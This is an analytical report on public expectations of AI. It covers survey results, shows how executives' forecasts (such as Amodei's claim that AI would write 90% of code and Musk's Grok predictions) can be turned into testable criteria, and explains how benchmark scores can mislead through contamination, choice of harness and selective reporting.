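| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | More than half |
| Economic growth in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The second and third rows include only US adults with jobs. The researchers calculated the 17.1% growth in the last row by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, so it isn't a prediction that respondents made themselves.

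The two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do. They also linked AI to unemployment in much the same way, since people in both groups who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected more people to be out of work. They disagreed mostly about how fast AI will improve and how much time it will save. Sacher and colleagues think this disagreement comes from different experience of the technology. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public.

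People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work at Anthropic, so the staff's expectations don't simply reflect better information. The 91% covers only the 1,334 people who answered.

The public's 39% leaves out people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the public, depending on the question. If everyone who was asked is included, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery falls to between 31% and 34%. The polling company, Morning Consult, drew the 10,980 participants from an *opt-in panel*, which anyone can join. Weighting can correct the mix of ages and incomes in such a panel, but people who like answering questions online may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and income.

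Morning Consult asked the questions again between 17 and 24 September, after Astra's release, Huang's announcement of AGI and Amodei's essay. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change in any answer. Each survey included thousands of people, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But OpenAI had also disclosed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that month, which gave people who heard about it a reason to expect more discoveries regardless of what Huang said. The economic growth implied by the public's answers barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%.

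Swedes were more sceptical in 2024. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 people, about a quarter of the random sample invited. Of these, 82.6% thought AI would lead to major medical breakthroughs, and 40.9% expected a major increase in unemployment. Only 28.4% thought computers or robots would ever do every type of job as well as people, and most of them expected this to take more than 20 years.

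Yet 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. It seems odd that more people expected superintelligence than human-level AI. One possible reason is that the question about jobs included physical work, so someone who expected a brilliant machine that couldn't fix a roof would have answered no. Another is that many people hadn't thought about either question before the survey and answered each on its own. If so, the percentages may not reflect considered forecasts.

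### Expecting more and liking it less

Americans have become less enthusiastic about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if leaders' optimism spread to the public. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen participants. It leaves out opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 appeared to agree that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

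All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, although the questions differed. The longest series comes from Pew, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. In 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one: 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and most of the rest felt both equally. Most of that change had happened by June 2025, when the figures were 50% and 10% (Pew Research Center, 2026). The small differences between the 2025 and 2026 samples could be due to chance.

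Feelings about AI are a poor guide to beliefs about its abilities, since someone may be concerned because they think AI works. In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026 that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These people probably take AI seriously, but they don't necessarily expect it to threaten human survival. A person who put the risk at 1% could honestly have answered "very concerned".

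Small changes in wording also affect survey answers about the economy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to speed up economic growth without creating jobs. Their overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. A different survey had asked in the spring whether AI's impact on the economy would be positive or negative, and only 19% said positive. The two results are compatible if people expect the economy to grow but the gains to go to others.

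Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers did not think their own would disappear. *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, found that 64% of Americans expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expect more. Leaders who predict mass unemployment are therefore telling most people something they already believe about the country, though they doubt it will happen to them.

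The tone of the news doesn't explain these attitudes well. Carma classed most coverage in 2025 as positive, but the American public was mostly negative throughout. The comparison is rough because Carma's articles came from 37 markets and the surveys covered only the United States. Still, it suggests that readers don't simply adopt the tone of the news they read.

### Do people trust the companies?

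People may discount a company's claims about AI if they don't trust the company. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online through the polling company YouGov. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of its own industry, though it uses the results to argue for the safety rules it has proposed.

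The survey question was about who should decide, not who tells the truth. A person might believe Altman's account of what a model can do and still not want him to decide how the world uses it. The survey also asked about companies as a group, and people may not trust Altman, Amodei and Huang equally. So we can't read the 15% as the share of Americans who would believe a chief executive's forecast.

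The same people thought quite highly of the products. For research, 75% said AI was at least as good as humans, and 44% said so for customer service and support, the lowest share among the 14 kinds of work they were asked about. Most people can form such opinions without relying on Altman's claims, because they or someone they know have used a chatbot. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used AI. Anthropic suggests two reasons, that users learn to work with the tool and that they discover its limits. Optimistic people may also be quicker to try new things.

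### Attention, belief and action

People who hear about a leader may not believe the leader's claims, and those who do may not act on them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about all three in two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, with 1,241 people answering both. The table compares the results in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
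|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 16% | 21% |
| Expected AI to affect the country negatively over ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Thought the government had done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Opposed new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Attention hardly changed, and the small changes in beliefs about AI's effect on the country and in support for regulation could easily be chance. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, far more than the margin of error. People can object to a data centre near their homes without becoming more pessimistic about AI, and the survey didn't ask why they objected. Electricity prices are one possible reason, since 38% had said in the spring that AI would make household utility costs worse.

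Opposition to a data centre in a survey is only an opinion, but it is closer to action than a view of the next ten years, because residents can raise it at a planning meeting. It may also matter more to a company that needs sites for its computers than whether those residents believe in AGI.

Survey totals can stay stable while people change their minds in opposite directions. Among those who took part in both Annenberg surveys, the correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of the difference is noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice even when their views haven't changed. But some participants may have become more hopeful while others lost hope, and leaders' claims could have influenced both groups. For example, an optimistic forecast from Altman might excite a programmer and frighten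 a translator, leaving the average of their answers unchanged.

People can also believe that AI is capable and still not want to use it. In Anthropic's survey, people were more willing to use AI for the kinds of work they thought it did well. But nearly half wanted no AI in their own job for research and data analysis, which were among the tasks they rated it best at.

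## How can a public statement be turned into a testable claim?

Whether the public expects too much from AI depends on which forecasts come true, and leaders rarely phrase a forecast so that anyone can mark it right or wrong. Someone who wants to check one has to write *resolution criteria*, rules fixed in advance that say what will count as the prediction coming true or failing. Getting from a remark to such rules takes eight steps:

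1. Find the speaker's original words, including the question they were answering and the sentences on either side.
2. Identify the kind of claim, such as a comparison, a dated forecast or a figure about the company's own use of AI. One remark may contain several.
3. Define every term that could change the answer.
4. Fix the population (whose work, which users, which tasks) and the unit of measurement.
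5. Turn phrases like "in six months" into a calendar date.
6. Record how confident the speaker claimed to be, and leave this blank if they gave no indication.
7. Name the source of data that will settle the question, with a second choice in case the first never appears.
8. Write the criteria before looking at the outcome.

The last step matters because someone who already knows the result can usually find a definition that gives the verdict they want, often without noticing. The terms in Dario Amodei's forecast about computer code, for example, can be defined in many ways.

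### What Amodei said

On 10 March 2025, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked Amodei whether AI would help people do more or leave them idle. According to the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he replied that programming was among the areas where AI was advancing fastest. He then said of a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code": "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He immediately added that a programmer would still have to decide what the program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

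Amodei's answer contains two dated forecasts and a qualification. The first was due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and it is fair to give him until the later date. The second was due on 10 March 2026.

Amodei gave no probability for either forecast. Earlier in the talk he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident, but that was about models matching Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, so applying that number to the code forecast would misquote him. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an autumn 2025 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes its own sensible guess at the missing probability. If "three to six months" meant that Amodei's middle estimate was about four and a half months, he was implying roughly a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months.

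The second forecast is harder to test because of the word "may". Amodei was right if AI wrote essentially all code by March 2026, but he wasn't necessarily wrong if it didn't, because he had only called it possible. A checker can record only that he considered it a serious possibility.

### Ninety percent of what?

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's code, but then spoke of a "world" in which AI writes the code, which suggests everyone's. The forecast is much harder to meet under the second reading, because many companies adopt new tools slowly and some forbid their programmers to send code to an outside AI service.

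The unit of measurement matters just as much. Programmers *merge* code when they accept it into the shared collection that their colleagues build on and the company may release. They usually merge changes in batches, and a company can count either the batches or the lines in them. Suppose a team merges ten batches, nine written by Claude at 20 lines each and one written by a person at 820 lines. Claude wrote 90% of the batches but only 18% of the lines.

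A third choice is how to count AI-drafted code that a person rewrote. If an AI drafts 100 lines and a programmer replaces 60 of them before merging, the AI drafted all of the code but wrote only 40% of what the company kept. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote 90% of frontend code (the part of a website or app that users see), but he included code that AI had only "initially drafted in some way".

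Redwood Research charitably interpreted the forecast as a claim about Anthropic and specified which code would count. It included merged code of a kind that human employees sometimes write, even if nobody would have bothered to write that particular code without AI. It excluded bulk model output used to train other models, and probably also short single-use scripts. Without these exclusions, a team could reach 90% by having a model generate millions of lines of a kind that programmers don't write.

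With these choices made, criteria for the first forecast could have read as follows in March 2025:

> By 10 September 2025, AI will have written at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code during the previous 30 days. A line counts as AI-written if no person changed it before the merge. If Anthropic publishes a figure and the method behind it, that figure settles the question. Otherwise, the best-documented outside estimate does.

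Anyone who writes such criteria now already knows the outcome, as Redwood did when it published its analysis after the deadline. A checker who starts after a claim's deadline should therefore list all the reasonable readings of the claim and give a verdict on each.

### The verdict under each reading

Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged across Anthropic in autumn 2025, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Its estimate for the whole company was closer to 90% than to 50% when it counted all code that was at all useful, including throwaway scripts. These estimates are based on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't reproduce them. But they fit the range Amodei gave that September, "70, 80, 90%", of which only the top figure meets his forecast.

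| Reading | Share in autumn 2025 | Was it 90% by 10 September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Perhaps 40% | No |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Lines merged by some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Roughly, yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% | Unclear |
| Code Anthropic shipped without a person rewriting it | No figure | Unknown |

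The 40% in the top row is the least reliable number in the table. The Information got it by asking Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that companies put into use. Nadella gave a similar figure for Microsoft in April 2025, 20 to 30% in some projects. These figures are imprecise, but they are so far below 90% that better data would be unlikely to show that the forecast was right on the broad reading.

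The share of Anthropic's own code written by Claude kept rising. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. Cherny was describing only his own work, and the head of a product has more reason than most to rely on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged across the company, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In its registration statement of October 2026, Anthropic told investors that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports the same figure from the amended version of 2 November.

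If the May figure was still below 90%, Anthropic passed that level 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, roughly two to three times his outer limit of six months. Redwood expected the forecast to take 9 to 15 months to come true on a reasonable definition, so its sceptical estimate may also have been slightly too short. The comparison is imperfect because Redwood counted merged lines, while the filing refers to "contributions".

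### What "over 90%" leaves open

Another figure in the filing helps to interpret the 90%. Anthropic's engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude wrote very little of it. If Claude's share by volume had been exactly 90%, the remaining tenth would have been 4.5 times as much as an engineer's entire output in 2024. It is hard to believe that people who now delegate most of their programming also type four times as much by hand. For the human part merely to stay at its 2024 level, Claude's share would have to be

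1 − 1/45 ≈ 97.8%.

So either Claude wrote well over 90% of the code by volume, or the two figures count different things. Which is true matters for the second forecast, because many people would accept 98% as "essentially all" but not 91%. Even 98% in September 2026 would have come six months after the date Amodei mentioned.

The multiple of 45 is much higher than the figure in Anthropic's earlier report, which put the typical engineer's output in the second quarter at eight times the 2024 level. Output may have risen sharply over the summer. "Typical" may also refer to the median engineer, while a few people running many agents at once pull up the average.

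The amount of code written also doesn't measure how much useful work was done. Redwood guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader of its post replied that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising if the company still checked the code it merged. This disagreement doesn't affect Amodei's forecast, which was about who writes the code, not how much it is worth.

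Much less is known about the rest of the industry. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. A project counts whether the agent wrote one line or all of them, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the code AI wrote. Anthropic also hasn't published how much of the code Claude writes its engineers rewrite before merging it.

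Amodei's qualification has proved more accurate than his dates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This division of labour is close to the one Amodei described, though the data come from Anthropic's own customers.

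### How speakers escape a failed forecast

About seven months after the forecast, Amodei recalled in an interview with Marc Benioff that he had predicted AI would write 90% of code within six months. He said some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true." Benioff asked whether Claude now wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied, "On many teams, not uniformly."

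This is *narrowing the scope afterwards*. In two sentences, the claim went from covering code in general to covering code at Anthropic and some partners, and then only the code of certain teams. Each statement may be defensible, but a forecast about whichever teams turn out to use AI most can hardly fail. Several news articles repeated the first answer without the correction. Redwood blames Amodei for this more than it blames the reporters, because he never clearly withdrew the claim.

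Redwood also narrowed the scope by judging the forecast on Anthropic's code. But it announced this choice, explained that a test on all professional programming would look substantially worse for Amodei, and still found that the forecast had failed.

A speaker can also *redefine a term*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk described Grok 4.5, a new model from SpaceX's AI business, as "an Opus-class model". Opus is a line of Anthropic models that improves with each version, and Musk did not say which version he meant. If users found Grok 4.5 weaker than the newest Opus, he could say he had meant an older one. A checker can prevent this by recording which version was current when the speaker made the comparison, or by asking which one the speaker meant.

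Another problem is reading "could" as "will". A leader says that something could happen by next year, headlines report that it will, and the leader benefits from the stronger version. If it doesn't happen, the leader can point to the original "could". If it does, hardly anyone remembers the hedge and the leader gets full credit. The only consistent rule is to treat "could" the same way in both cases, so a speaker who risked nothing if the event didn't happen should get at most a little credit if it does.

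A wide margin of error can also make a forecast hard to prove wrong. In a 2026 interview, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast covering a decade, but if it were applied to a forecast of three to six months, almost any result would count as a success.

### How critics make a claim fail

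Critics can change a claim too. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of "the code", but The Information reported this as 90% of "all code", and Claude graded that version "F". "The code" can legitimately be read as all code, but readers who see only the altered wording can't tell that this is an interpretation, or that another one would have come much closer to passing.

Redwood thinks the forecast failed, but it also says that people often misinterpret Amodei. Its main example is his twelve-month forecast, which many people repeat without the "may". Without that word, he appears to have promised that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026, and to have broken that promise.

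Amodei complained of a different distortion in September 2025, saying that people thought the forecast was false because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. Employment figures can't refute his forecast about code, because in the same answer he had explained what programmers would still have to do. He also said that AI would eventually take over those tasks, but he gave no date.

Admirers and reporters can also change a claim in the speaker's favour. A headline in The Decoder said that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, but the article said more than 80% of the code going into production. After the October filing, the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) referred to Claude's code instead of Anthropic's. A reader could easily conclude that Claude was building itself, although the filing covers the company's code in general and people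 still direct the development of new models.

The best protection against these problems is to keep the original sentence next to the test. A critic should also be able to say what result would have counted as a success. Redwood meets this standard because it stated its criteria and named the interpretation of Amodei's claim under which he might be right.

Redwood worried that its own post would discourage leaders from making specific predictions. If a chief executive had said only that AI would "transform programming", Redwood would have had nothing specific to check. It therefore proposed praising leaders who make checkable short-term forecasts, and criticizing leaders more for refusing to admit a wrong forecast than for making one. By that standard, Amodei deserves credit for his March 2025 forecast and criticism for his "absolutely true" remark.

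### Criteria for an open claim

On 10 November 2026, Musk wrote on X that the unreleased Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The admission about Grok 4.8 could lose him customers immediately, while the prediction carries no penalty before the new year. Since nobody knows the outcome yet, a checker can decide how to test the prediction before seeing the result.

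According to the summary of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Grok 5 "could" overtake Opus 5.5 within months, which is a weaker claim than that it will. Anyone who plans to judge Musk by this forecast should save a copy of his post, in case he changes or deletes it, and use the post's verb rather than the summary's.

This prediction should also be kept separate from what Musk had said eight weeks earlier. In September he wrote that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话* (2026). When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he answered that it would be Grok 5. If Grok 5 narrowly beats Opus 5.5, that would fulfil the November prediction but would not settle whether Grok 5 surpasses everything then available or is AGI.

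The claim makes a comparison and gives a date, but "pass" is vague because Musk named no measure. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes two that would fit. Its Intelligence Index combines results from many kinds of test, and its Agentic Index covers tool use and tasks with many steps. The choice of index could decide whether the claim counts as true. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that in August Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Intelligence Index. A week later, Musk shared a post in which Grok 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Agentic Index and tied with Claude Opus 5 at 59 points, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

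Musk doesn't seem to rely on the Agentic Index alone. In September he described Grok 4.7 as roughly equal to Opus 5.0, although the older Grok 4.6 had already caught up with Opus 5.0 on that index. The Intelligence Index is the better choice for testing a general word like "pass" because it covers more kinds of work. No single index measures everything that makes a model useful, but choosing one in advance is fairer than waiting until February and picking the one that favours Musk or his critics.

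The prediction comes true if both of these conditions hold:

- By the end of 10 February 2027, members of the public can use a model called Grok 5, with or without paying.
- On the version of the Intelligence Index in use on 10 November 2026, Artificial Analysis scores that model at least one full point above Claude Opus 5.5, with each model at its best publicly available setting.

Otherwise it fails, with some further rules for awkward cases:

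- If Grok 5 is not out by the deadline, the prediction has failed. Results from inside the company do not count.
- A tie is a failure, because Musk said Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5, not match it.
- Artificial Analysis may publish its score after the deadline, as long as it tested the Grok 5 that was available by then.
- If the company has stopped running the old version of the index, the oldest later version that includes both models replaces it.
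- A newer Opus does not raise the bar, and a weaker one does not lower it.
- Musk stated no probability, so the record shows none.

The date gives Musk the benefit of the doubt, since "two or three months" could also mean 10 January. The rule about release is stricter. Musk might object that he was comparing the models, not promising a launch date, but without the rule he could delay Grok 5 indefinitely and the prediction would never fail. If the model comes out in March and easily beats Opus 5.5, it would be fair to record the prediction as "failed by the deadline, true a month late". Readers can then judge Musk's punctuality separately from the strength of his models.

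## What can benchmarks and independent tests show?

Under these criteria, whether Musk's forecast about Grok 5 counts as correct depends on a single number, the model's score on the Intelligence Index. Such a score depends on the model and on many choices by the tester, and a reader who doesn't know about those choices can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate score.

### How a tester produces a score

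Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the fifth version of its index on 27 October 2026. This version combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category that covers factual knowledge and reasoning.

One of the nine, FrontierCode 2.0, consists of 132 programming tasks from open-source projects. The tester connects the model to a *harness*, a program that lets the model read files, run commands and work in many steps. The model attempts each task three times, and an attempt succeeds only if the project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, would accept the change. FrontierCode makes up 15% of the index, so a ten-point gain on it raises a model's index score by 1.5 points.

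The harness alone can change a score greatly, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The grader can also affect scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that mark the answers in three of its tests and corrected errors in a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model.

Chance also plays a part. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on FrontierCode with 46%, ahead of three models on 42%. If the 132 tasks are a random sample of such work, the standard error of the top score is

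√(0.46 × 0.54 / 132) ≈ 4.3 percentage points,

which is more than the lead. All the models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than this suggests. Still, a different set of 132 tasks might well have put another model first.

Testers also replace tests that have become too easy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because the best models had *saturated* it, meaning that their scores were close to the highest achievable. Harder tests bring scores down. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the index of early September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). By November, Meta's own page listed it at 37, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026). The two figures may come from different settings of the model,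 but most of the drop probably comes from the new tests. Muse Wonder, a later and stronger Meta model, scored 44 in November, so someone who compared that score with the earlier 62 would wrongly conclude that Meta's models were getting worse.

### How a high score can mislead

A model can get a high score because its developers trained it on the answers. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, which may include a published test and its solutions. Suppose a test has 200 questions, a model has seen 40 of them with their answers, and it can solve half of the rest. It gets 40 + 80 = 120 right, or 60%, but would score only 50% on new questions. *Life After Llama* mentions an allegation, which Meta denied, that the training data of Llama 4, the company's main model of 2025, contained benchmark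 answers.

Testers try to prevent this by keeping questions or answers secret, and tests that do so now make up 60% of the Intelligence Index. But a company can still train a model on tasks that closely resemble those in a secret test, so that its scores improve more than its general ability. Critics call this "benchmaxxing".

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the post that launched the model, addresses the complaint about benchmaxxing by comparing results on the kinds of task Meta had trained for with results on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. This is a good way to look for benchmaxxing, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because only Meta knows which tasks it trained for.

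A company can also choose which results to publish. Six models from five companies each lead at least one of the nine tests in the new Intelligence Index, so all five companies could truthfully advertise a first place.

More computing also raises scores. Most recent models have an effort setting that controls how long they work on a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, but the average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Its low-effort score is one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, at full effort. A customer who reads about the score of 58 but uses the low setting will get much weaker performance.

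Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ,

which is 65% for ten attempts. Whether the 65% means anything depends on whether the user can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses from a chatbot has no such test. For tasks that nobody will check, it is more useful to know how often the model succeeds every time. A model that is right 90% of the time gets five attempts in a row right only 59% of the time.

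Finally, the model tested may not be the one on sale. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta manipulated Llama 4's published results, making the model appear more capable than the version most users got. Readers could not have discovered this from the score alone, because it required someone to test the public version.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A well-documented case from 2024 and 2025 involves several of these problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One of its best results was on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. The problems can take experts hours or days to solve. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". *Test-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. According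 to Candid.Technology, the next-best model had solved 2%.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the public version and published its result on 18 April. The model solved about 10% of the problems.

Epoch suggested three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better harness, it might have used more computing power, or the two might have used different problems. OpenAI's figure could refer to an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

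The last explanation can't account for the whole gap if the later set contained all the earlier problems. A model that solved a quarter of the earlier 180 problems (45) and none of the 110 added ones would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. So the harness, the computing or the model itself must have made some difference. The ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was different from the one it had tested. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

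In fairness to OpenAI, Chen had mentioned the unusual computing settings behind the 25% score, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the company's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. But most people remembered the 25%, and Epoch could not confirm that any model released to customers was that good.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. That access is a good reason to distrust a high score that OpenAI reports itself. But the released o3 failed about nine in ten of the questions Epoch used, even though OpenAI had the solutions to most of them, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

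In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, a later and harder part of FrontierMath. This makes o3's 10% well out of date as evidence that AI is bad at mathematics.

### Was GPT-5 a PhD-level expert?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said that using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic. He was describing a feeling, which nobody can refute, but most listeners will have heard a claim about ability. That claim covers both depth ("PhD-level") and breadth ("any topic"), and the evidence for depth was much better.

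GPQA Diamond was the obvious test of depth, because specialists had written its questions to be hard even for people with PhDs in the subject. Experts recruited by OpenAI had scored about 70% in their own fields. GPT-5 pro, the most capable version, scored 88.4% without tools, according to OpenAI's launch figures. Altman's comparison was therefore fair for multiple-choice science questions, and even slightly understated the model's performance on them.

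Humanity's Last Exam was a better test of breadth. Academics from many fields contributed its roughly 2,500 questions, which range from advanced mathematics to hummingbird anatomy and translating ancient inscriptions. GPT-5 scored about 25% without tools, and GPT-5 pro scored 42% with them. No human expert would get close to 25% on the whole exam, because it covers so many fields outside any one person's expertise. But Altman had compared GPT-5 with an expert on whatever topic the user chose, and it got most of the questions written by such experts wrong.

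*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), which introduced the test of the same name, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Later models have scored much higher. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

The rise from 8% to 74.2% exaggerates the improvement somewhat. The organisers had kept only questions that the leading models of the time failed, so those models were bound to score badly, and almost any new model would have done better. Fable also had tools. It is fairer to compare Fable with GPT-5 pro, which scored 42%. On that comparison, the share of wrong answers still fell from 58% to about 26% in 15 months.

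Artificial Analysis found comparable scores on HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of HLE, so the rise doesn't depend only on how companies test their own models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% overall, 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on those that mainly require knowledge. This profile is odd by human standards, since we tend to think of experts as people who know a lot.

An exam can't settle whether a model can work like a PhD-level expert. People earn a PhD by finding a question worth asking and spending years on it, often trying several approaches that fail, whereas every question in Humanity's Last Exam has a short answer that somebody already knows. Altman's claim was roughly right about science exams but wrong about "any topic", and the test scores of August 2025 were little evidence of how well models could do research.

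### Did Muse Wonder lead on agent tasks?

On 12 October 2026, Meta introduced the models Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full, saying they "deliver state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks". On 9 November, the standard Muse Wonder had a score of 44 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence* (2026). The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had scored 58 two weeks earlier.

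The index score of 44 does not quite refute Meta's claim, because it belongs to the standard version of Muse Wonder, while most of Meta's best results came from Muse Wonder Full. The index also includes tests of factual knowledge and physics, whereas Meta's claim was about agents. We therefore have to look at the individual tests.

Meta published 14 results comparing its two models with three rivals. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (박, 2026), a Korean breakdown of the launch, counts a Muse Wonder model first in seven of them and Opus 5.5 first in six others. Some of the seven wins are less impressive than they look. Meta's score of 85.6 on MemoryBench came from an internal test. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Meta reported 57.5 for Muse Wonder Full, but the official leaderboard lists it at 53.1, only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

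Availability also matters, because Meta's API, which businesses use to connect their own products to its models, offers only the standard version. That version beat all three rivals on four of the 14 tests. Customers can use Full only with a subscription to Meta's programming tool at $50 a month or more.

Artificial Analysis's own results are consistent with this. Full led one of the nine tests in the new index, GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long documents. On AutomationBench-AA, one of the agent tests, the standard Muse Wonder scored 68.1%, level with GPT-6 Astra but behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78%. Other companies' models also led the tests of long office projects and of work in a command-line terminal.

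Meta's claim is true if "state-of-the-art" means the best score on some agent tests, but these results don't support a claim to the best agent overall. The standard version also looks expensive, at $6.95 per task on the index, compared with $6.24 for Astra, which scored 57.

Full's ranking depended on the version of the Intelligence Index. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Full scored 56 at launch, three points above Astra. A new version of the index came out two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50, so Full can have scored at most 50. Astra scored 57, which put Full at least seven points behind it, although neither company had released a new model.

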